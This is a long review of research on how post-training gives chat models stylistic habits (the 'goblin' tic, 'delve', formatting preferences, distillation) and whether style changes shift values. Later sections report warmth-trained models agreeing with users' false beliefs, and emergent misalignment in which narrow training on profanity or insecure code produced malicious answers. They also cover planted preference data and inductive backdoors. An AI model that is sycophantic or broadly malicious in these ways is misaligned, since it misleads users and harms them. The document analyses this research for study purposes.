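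Rewards can also be exactly equal, as when a program scores every correct solution 1. The exponential term then cancels, and correct solutions keep their earlier relative probabilities whatever the value of β. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training. They count this as collapse too, because the model still gives one correct answer much less often than the other. But the imbalance was there from the start, so it doesn't explain why correct answers become more alike than they were in the base model.

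*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof starts from the same optimum and relies on the fact that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. But a second kind of answer with a probability of 10^−43 will practically never appear.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts the resulting pressure. An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also criticises plain reward maximisation for leading to collapse. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answers, and a weak penalty allows something close to that.

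Since the rewards determine the optimum, changing them can restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues pick one good answer z as a reference point and replace the reward of every answer above a quality threshold with:

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Good answers that were less likely before training get a larger bonus, and at the new optimum all good answers are equally likely. Language models and models that design molecules reportedly produce better and more varied outputs with this bonus.

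It is less clear how closely ordinary training follows this theory. In Kirk and colleagues' summaries, a stronger KL penalty reduced variety instead of preserving it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. In the two Olmo studies, most of the loss of variety on open-ended prompts came during SFT, which has no reward to maximise.

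## Can particular habits be traced to particular rewards or data?

Training can in theory turn a slight preference into a strong habit, but to show that this happened to a particular word, one has to find a reward or a set of examples that favours it and, ideally, retrain the model without that reward or those examples. Companies could do this for their own models, but they seldom publish such work. The most detailed public account is about the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models.

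### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins back to GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. It saw no reason for alarm at the time.

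With GPT-5.4 the rise was larger, and OpenAI found a pattern in it. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response elsewhere:

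(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A playful prompt could cause some of this by itself, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must be at least 21 to get this percentage. Even 16 out of 21 would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.03) if the datasets were independent.

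Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as creature words became more common with the prompt, they also increased without it, by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change in one can easily carry over to the other. The spread was probably small in absolute terms. If the ratio of 78 to 1 held throughout, a rise from 78 to 156 mentions under the Nerdy prompt would correspond to a rise from 1 to 2 in the same number of responses without it.

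The habit could also return through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI reuses some of a model's answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a word one model picked up can enter the next model's training data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are excluded.

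This is good evidence that the habit had spread beyond the prompt. The evidence that the reward started it is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a model without that reward. The reward was for playfulness, and the answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If goblins disappear from later models, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

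Outsiders can't check the rewards, the training answers or the SFT data. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the creature answers scored, or whether the reward came from people or from a model. But LM Arena, a site where people compare chat models, published a plot showing the rise of creature words across successive GPT models.

Even the rise was easy to miss. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, reports asking several GPT models for a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. Asked for a favourite word starting with G and ending with N, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. The post presents these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But the habit was using goblins in metaphors, which ten one-word answers can't measure.

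### Did Nigerian raters teach models to "delve"?

An older theory is that some of these habits came from the raters. Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarises the journalist Alex Hern's April 2024 argument. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary, so raters hired in Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low, may have taught the models to favour words like "delve".

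In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for annotators' influence on the style of Meta's Llama models. In March 2024 the data company Scale AI cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan from Remotasks, its rating platform. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Meta used Remotasks, Nigerians could have rated answers for Llama 2 but probably not for Llama 3.1.

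Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models respond to two standard sets of prompts. The next step was to compare the word pairs in their text with those in a Nigerian corpus of 400,000 words and an American one of about 7 million, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. For each model, Chooi then calculated:

gap = distance to American English − distance to Nigerian English

A larger gap means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. One model's gap means little by itself, because the two corpora differ in size and content. Subtracting the base model's gap from the chat model's gives the change that came with post-training. Subtracting Llama 3.1's change from Llama 2's then removes any effect of post-training that the two models share. In this difference-in-differences design, the remainder is the estimated effect of the raters, assuming post-training would otherwise have changed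 both models' gaps equally.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The gap grew by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Both chat models ended up further from both corpora than their base models were, but Llama 2 moved away from the Nigerian corpus less than from the American one. Chooi's description of Llama 2 moving toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away from it is therefore true only relative to American English. Chooi gives no margin of error, so the difference of 0.0049 between the two changes could be noise.

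The raters' involvement is also an inference. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and notes that Meta later bought 49% of the company, but there is no record of who rated Llama 2's answers. Meta may also have collected some of Llama 3.1's data before March 2024. It changed other parts of post-training between the two releases, including the SFT data, and any of these changes could have affected the gap.

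A further problem, which Chooi acknowledges, is that the corpora differ in subject matter as well as nationality. The word pairs that most strongly link Llama 2's chat version with the Nigerian corpus include "of the", "it is" and "should be". Those linking Llama 3.1's with the American corpus include "do you", "it's a" and "and then". These look like the differences between a report and a conversation, wherever the writers come from. Chooi replies that if post-training just made models formal, both should have moved away from contractions, whereas Llama 3.1 moved toward them. But Meta may just have trained Llama 3.1 to sound more conversational.

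As for "delve", the counts are tiny:

| Text | Occurrences of "delve" | Per million word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian corpus | 5 | 12 |
| American corpus | 22 | 3 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2 chat | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 12 | 49 |

Chooi sensibly draws no conclusion from these figures. Taken at face value, they don't favour the theory, since the chat model from after the shutdown used "delve" more often. Both chat models also used it more than the Nigerian writers did, so the raters' own usage couldn't explain the rate unless training amplified it. Juzek and Ward found a slight preference for chat-model words among mostly African raters, but their experiment provides no evidence about "delve" because they had removed every abstract containing it.

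It is also unclear how closely a reward model would pick up its raters' variety of English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) gave ten reward models the same content in Standard American and African American English. Eight showed a statistically significant difference in average score, but the effects were small and changed direction with the topic. Pooled scores were higher for the standard version on algorithm problems and for the African American version on planning problems. Because the study varied only the dialect of the answers, testing the effect of the raters' dialect would require giving two groups of raters the same SFT model and the same prompts, as Chooi suggests.

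### Planting a preference in the data

Experiments in which researchers control the preference data give much firmer evidence. *From Lists to Emojis* starts with 71,600 pairs of answers and removes those with lists or bold text. It then adds a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer has the formatting and the rejected one is the same answer without it. To test the resulting reward models, the researchers used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, again identical in everything else:

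| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% amounts to about 500 pairs. So few were enough partly because the rest of the data had no formatting that could contradict them, and the answers in each planted pair differed in nothing else that the reward model could learn from. In ordinary preference data, answers with lists also differ in length and content, so the same effect would probably take more pairs.

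The researchers then used these reward models to train the Llama 3 8B chat model. It wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and DPO trained it on the answers with the highest and lowest scores for each prompt. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training. The reward model with planted bold pairs increased bold text the most. But even the reward model without planted pairs increased formatting, although it had almost no preference for lists. Perhaps the formatted answers were also better or more thorough, so rewarding those qualities increased formatting too.

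The effect was stronger when training ran in rounds, with the model writing new answers each time. One round on 20,000 prompts, starting from an SFT model, added about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also had a stronger effect than ordinary DPO. The paper attributes this to such methods continually exploring and exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The KL penalty may matter just as much. It started at 0.01 for PPO, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and training in rounds measured it against a new reference model each time, so the penalty didn't hold the model close to its original starting point.

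These results seem to conflict with Ferrara and colleagues' finding that DPO barely changed how many answers contained Markdown. However, that study used ordinary human judgements of answers that differed in many ways besides format. *From Lists to Emojis* instead used a reward model with a planted preference to select among the model's own answers.

Existing reward models also differ a great deal. When answers differed only in emojis, one open preference model chose the version with emojis 15% of the time and another 97%. Training the same chat model with one or the other could push it in opposite directions, which may be one reason companies' models have different habits.

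Training the reward model to score format separately from quality cut its preference for bold text from 89% to between 52% and 55%, with little harm to its other judgements. This worked better than deleting all the formatted answers, which in one test removed 57% of the preference data and made the reward model worse at judging other things.

### Where reward models and people disagree

In *From Lists to Emojis*, the researchers added the preference to the data themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the Skywork collection, a preference dataset that developers use, and four reward models trained on it. The study covered length, lists, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 100 answers to have more of it, then rewrite those versions to reverse the change.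 Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps the side effects of rewriting from favouring either one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice was used.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. In the rewritten pairs, the preference for lists was 89.5%. People judging the rewritten pairs chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so the increase doesn't show that reward models exaggerate what raters like. The preference is stronger in these pairs because a list is easier to notice when it is the only real difference between two answers.

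Jargon is a better example of exaggeration. In the training pairs, raters chose the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time. But in the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, usually by favouring jargon too much. The same happened with vagueness. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. So a chat model could pick up a habit from its reward model that people don't like.

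Bharadwaj and colleagues then took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the results. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models hadn't favoured more than people did before this training. This shows that changing the data can change a reward model's preferences, at least for short English exchanges. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so it isn't known how much its writing would have changed.

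Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models tend to give common words higher scores. All ten models tested did this when the prompt asked about the "best" thing. After correction for how positive the words were, the effect remained clear in only two models for the "best" thing, but in eight for the "worst" thing. The paper suggests that the bias may come from word frequencies in the pretraining text. Such a bias would work against a rare word like "delve", so it can't be a general explanation for chat-model vocabulary.

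The preference for "rather than" that Zamaraeva and colleagues found in four reward models also depends on how writers use the phrase. In sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four models clearly favoured the original "rather than" clause over a replacement. The models most favoured the clauses that had annoyed one of the study's two annotators. There was no such link for the other annotator, so this is only a hint that the reward models favour the phrase where people find it empty.

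A reward model can favour the style of a particular chat model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how closely reward scores follow the styles of different models. On average, style accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of answers, but for some models the figure was 4 to 16%. Raters or developers could therefore pass on a model's style without thinking about it, although copying its answers directly is much more effective.

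### Habits inherited from other models

Distillation means training a model on answers written by a stronger one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains that laboratories often train a large model only for internal use and have it produce data for other models. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, training on the answers of two related models greatly reduced variety. Distillation can also pass on details of the stronger model's style.

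The clearest test is in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, where Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of two models had written a text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one experiment, they used SFT to train two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. In the other, they trained one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, separately on answers from the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, and the classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

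Together, the experiments show that SFT data can matter much more to a model's recognisable style than the base model does. The classifier only compared the trained models with each other, so the experiments don't show that these models wrote just like their teachers. The classifier also doesn't identify which habits the models inherited.

Layout habits can probably be traced to post-training. When Sun and colleagues removed everything but the Markdown from texts by four chat models, a classifier could still identify which model had written a text 77.7% of the time. For base models, its accuracy was 38.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the base models were continuing web pages while the chat models were answering requests, but it suggests that most differences in layout between companies' models appear after pretraining.

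Grammar can also help identify a student model's teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) shows that student models keep some of their teacher's syntactic templates, the sequences of parts of speech described earlier. These templates helped identify the teacher, but the best score was only about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) introduces SCOUT, a method that also relies on syntax but compares the student's current answers with those of each possible teacher. It identified the documented teacher of every student model tested, including models that had been trained further. However, the true teacher was always among the candidates, which an outsider investigating a closed model couldn't count on.

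Models trained on the same data can still be told apart. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) pretrained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model's size and random starting weights may therefore leave traces in its text. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and had no post-training.

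The habits of commercial models are much harder to trace this way. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from several models, not including xAI's Grok, then tested it on Grok's answers. It labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. Grok may have been trained on ChatGPT's text, which is common on the web. But the classifier could only assign answers to models in its training data, and two companies can also arrive at a similar style by collecting similar preferences.

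Complaints from users are weaker evidence still. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed discussions of current models in English and Chinese, including posts on the Chinese forum V2EX in which users criticised the coined expressions and convoluted sentences of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some users blamed distillation, which Wu and colleagues call speculation because users can't see how a company trained its model. The claim that preference tuning causes "not X but Y" is also weakly supported, since Boggia acknowledges that it extends Juzek and Ward's findings about single words to a whole construction. Advertising copy and motivational posts in the pretraining corpus are another possible source, but nobody has measured their effect either.

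## Does a change in style show a change in values?

The example answers and preference pairs that give a chat model its style also contain opinions. An answer about immigration, for example, may favour one side or none. Post-training could therefore change a model's values along with its style. Here, a model's values are the stances, priorities and moral judgements it expresses when researchers test it, whether or not it believes anything.

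### When do stances move?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' stances through post-training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, which they adapted from the PRISM prompts. Each model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's value on a topic T is the average of these estimates:

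v(T) = average of (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose) over all answers to questions about T

The drift during a training stage is v(T) at the end minus v(T) at the start. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

The researchers first applied SFT to base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used either WildChat, whose answers come from real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama's neutral share by 0.38, and almost all of the change came in the first 9% of training steps. Alpaca raised the supportive share by 0.15 and left the neutral share almost unchanged. Both models moved towards the most common stance in their training data, since GPT-4o rated 72.3% of the sampled WildChat answers as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers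 as supportive. Developers use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in stance is unintended.

A model can also be rated neutral because of how it answers. GPT-3.5 often declined to give opinions, and a model that copies this habit is rated neutral even if it would always pick the same side when forced to choose.

Next came preference tuning on two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The researchers used DPO, PPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the earlier model. They conclude that this stage caused little drift or none, but some of their figures for UltraFeedback look larger than that. This is how much the neutral share changed:

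| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Every figure is negative, and the largest is nearly two thirds the size of the shift that WildChat caused on immigration. PPO and SimPO moved the models from neutrality to support, while DPO moved them mostly to opposition on immigration and climate change. SFT on WildChat still made the largest change, but ordinary preference tuning seems to have made the models take sides more often.

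The training pairs help explain why the drift wasn't larger. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built pairs with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 0.53. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO had almost no effect unless the KL penalty was weak. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's stances, but the preferred and rejected answers need to take different stances.

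SFT changes style a great deal too. It removed most of the variety from the Olmo models' open-ended answers and shifted many more tokens than RLVR did. During SFT, style and stances both move towards the example answers, so a change in one is a fair sign that the other may have changed. Preference tuning can change one without the other. DPO reduced OLMo 2's tendency to follow a user's spelling by slightly more than SFT did, and training on pairs of answers that differ only in manner could cause that kind of change without affecting stances much.

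This comparison is loose because the results come from different models, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test RLVR. Putting their 550 questions to the public Olmo checkpoints would give both measurements for the same models.

### Values that come from pretraining

Reward models may inherit values from pretraining as well as a preference for common words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. The models scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. The researchers compared words for agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), with words for communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

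The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern was reversed for the negative questions. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, 2.33 of the Llama-based models' ten top-scoring answers were agency words, while the Gemma-based models had none in their top ten.

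The same difference shows up in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves give to these words, both in the chat versions and in the base versions. To find the largest differences between two chat models, the researchers treated one as if it were the result of training the other with a reward. The formula for the RLHF optimum then implies a reward proportional to the log of the ratio between their probabilities. If p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's, the score is:

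score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The score's first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating. When the models were asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, which means Llama favoured it most relative to Gemma. The asterisks that mark bold text scored lowest and "Love" second lowest, so these were the tokens Gemma favoured most relative to Llama. The asterisks are a matter of layout and "Love" is an apparent value, but the score doesn't separate the two kinds of difference.

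Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With a second dataset, they needed roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

Style seems easier to overwrite than values. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier could hardly tell the two models' text apart. Together, the two experiments suggest that one round of post-training can give two models nearly the same prose while leaving some inherited values in place. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different kinds of training and measurement.

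The reward-model results are also ambiguous, because ranking "freedom" above "love" is a preference between words as well as between values, and a one-word answer gives no way to separate the two. The researchers didn't train chat models with their reward models, so it isn't known how much of the difference would reach a finished assistant.

### Does the range of viewpoints shrink?

A model's average stance can stay the same while its range of views narrows. Suppose one model supports a policy in half of its answers to every question, while another always supports it on half of the questions and never on the rest. Both have the same average stance, v(T), but only the first gives a mixture of views on each question. Post-training made Olmo 3's answers on contested topics much more alike, but this doesn't show whether the model still represents people who think differently.

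Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked at this through what they call conceptual diversity. They used each model to simulate 150 people, either by raising the temperature or by adding a description of a person to the prompt. Each simulated person gave the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice. If people really have different associations, one person's two answers should be closer together than answers from two different people. For each word, the measure is:

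d = average over people of |own difference − difference between people| / √2

The differences are distances in a colour space designed to match human vision. People scored 15.82 in an earlier experiment, and every model scored lower. Preference tuning reduced the score by about another 0.5, a drop that is statistically clear but small compared with the human score.

In a second test, the simulated people judged which animals or politicians were most alike, and a statistical model estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of each. For real people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered it by 0.08 on average, though the Gemma pair was an exception. The language models also mostly failed to show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers target political subjects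 during alignment. But they report the failure for models in general, including those without preference tuning, so alignment can't be the whole explanation.

Nearly all the usable comparisons were between two models that had already had some post-training, because the only base model, Llama 2, gave too many invalid answers. The study therefore can't show how much range SFT had already removed. Also, not every pair compares a model with a further-trained version of itself. One compares Mistral's own chat model with Zephyr, which other developers built from the same base. Associating jealousy with green isn't a value, so the results are evidence about the range of viewpoints a model can produce and only indirectly about its opinions.

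### Training a tone and testing the judgement

A more direct approach is to train a model on a style alone and see what else changes. Methods that shape a model's manner, which developers call "character training", often aim for warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) isolated that trait by rewriting the answers in 3,667 real chatbot exchanges to sound warmer while keeping their content. They ran SFT with these answers on five chat models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and tested the models on questions with known answers.

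The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions, with error rates higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Agreeing with a mistaken user counts here as a matter of priorities, because it puts agreement ahead of accuracy.

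The experiment had unusually good controls. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the extra errors. The warm answers were shorter, but correcting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the change in one priority did not extend to this one.

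Rewriting an answer to sound warmer can also change its content. It is hard to make a correction sound caring without softening it, so the training answers may have agreed with users more as well as sounding warmer. Errors also increased on plain questions where the user stated no belief, which sycophancy can't explain.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, include a similar test of tone. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about food safety, in one of three versions. The first was accurate and plain, the second had the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine, and the third was false. Another copy of GPT-4.1 then rated the models' answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous):

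| Subject | Before training | Change: accurate, plain | Change: accurate, wellness voice | Change: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.41 | +0.86 |
| Hiring | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.46 | +0.77 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The control questions in the last row should have nothing to do with science, yet the wellness voice raised the score on them by more than it did on the science questions. Plain, accurate answers about food also lowered the control score from 0.34 to 0.07. These averages can't show whether the judge was partly rating how the answers sounded or the models' new outlook affected their answers on every subject.

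The researchers' other test is more informative. When users described dangerous delusions, the model with the wellness voice scored 0.58 for pushing back, down from 0.74 before training. When one user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the idea, while the retrained one expressed sympathy and called the wish to act understandable. Together with the warmth experiment, this result makes it likely that training some tones weakens a model's corrections of false beliefs. But both tones express an attitude to the reader or to evidence, and neither experiment trained a model on neutral features such as "furthermore" or participial clauses.

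### Swearing, taste and implied character

Some researchers have trained models on habits that reflect even less of an opinion. They were motivated by emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task (originally, writing insecure code) makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a Llama 3.1 8B chat model trained on about 2,000 profane answers about encyclopedia topics. A language model had rewritten the original answers to add swearing while keeping the facts, and two models had filtered out rewrites that were hostile or introduced speculation. A control model was trained on the original answers. The researcher read the 75 answers from the profane model that an automatic judge had rated worst. Ten were clearly malicious, two were merely selfish, and the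 other 63 were neither, though many were crude or odd. The control model gave no malicious answers.

The post takes this as a sign that the model had adopted the character of someone who swears a lot and is occasionally nasty. A simpler explanation is that a swear word changes which words are likely to follow it. The post suggests a good way to test this, by letting the original model continue each answer from its first swear word. If the original became just as nasty, the profane training would have changed little beyond the swearing. The current evidence is one person's reading of a small model's answers, which shows that a change of wording can come with some malice, but not how often.

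Training on aesthetic preferences can have similar effects. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained several models on unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that they became broadly misaligned. Experiments with altered preferences suggested that the unpopularity of the preferences was the cause. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports a broad shift even after training on scatological but harmless answers.

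Graham and colleagues found a similar effect on political views. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers about music that never mentioned politics. One version favoured country, and another favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. On prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, the country version scored 0.65 for extremity, compared with 0.09 before training. They also trained a model to praise classical music in the voice of a snobbish professor. It gave conservative answers about transgender people and left-leaning ones about the environment, which fits the model adopting a particular character better than a general move to the right.

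The same study cites *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), in which training a model on outdated bird names shifted its wider outlook. These names contain no opinions, but they suggest a writer from another time.

The clearest support for this reading comes from the original work on insecure code, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which found that the broad shift disappeared when the training data gave an innocent reason for the code, such as a computer security class. The examples still taught the model to write insecure code, so the difference must come from what they implied about the writer. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a reason why such habits spread. Models can learn the narrow task by itself, but the general solution is more stable and efficient, so training tends to produce it.

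There may be several such characters. *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist's preliminary follow-up to the profanity experiment, reports that the internal changes in different misaligned models form distinct clusters. If so, different changes in style could signal very different changes in values.

### When wording distorts the test

Most of these experiments use a language model as judge, and wording affects its scores. In the profanity experiment, the first version of the judge gave a harmless but profane account of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100. Telling the judge to ignore profanity reduced the bias but did not remove it. Some apparent changes in values are therefore changes in style that the judge has misclassified.

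Graham and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used a system prompt to make GPT-4.1 act as a market-minded economist. The tone changed strongly, which sometimes produced high scores, but the underlying views shifted less coherently. To guard against such errors in their main results, they also made the models choose between two options and scored only the letter chosen. The pattern across topics remained, so it was not an artifact of the judge's scoring.

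The main results come from training on 200 answers about economics. On average across other topics, right-leaning answers moved the model 0.19 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning answers moved it 0.17 to the left. The effect was weaker when the same answers were written in ChatGPT's usual assistant tone instead of academic prose. On OpinionsQA, an outside set of survey questions, the partisan score hardly changed. It was +0.05 before training, +0.01 after training on the right-leaning version and +0.07 after training on the left-leaning one.

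Even a forced choice can measure something shallower than an opinion. Graham and colleagues asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The original model chose the right-hand option ("right", "clockwise", "starboard" or "east") 47% of the time. This rose to 54 or 55% after training on right-leaning economics and fell to between 39 and 42% after training on left-leaning economics. These choices are not political views. Graham and colleagues suspect that a word association caused the shift, and some of the shift on political topics could have the same cause.

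### Essays that take no side

A model's neutral wording can also change what the people who use it appear to think. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of these relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written without access had been neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

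The study assigned access at random, but participants with access chose how heavily to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, and their essays would have been more neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The study also used only one question, and GPT-4o, which rated the stances, may have misclassified essays as neutral because their phrasing was impersonal and balanced. Heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were.

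A second experiment gives firmer evidence that a model can change an argument while changing the prose. Abdulhai and colleagues had three chat models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. When asked for general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, which presumably removed many phrases like "I think" that mark an opinion as the writer's own. The edits also moved the essays in a common direction in an embedding space, but this is weaker evidence than the reversed sentence because embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning.

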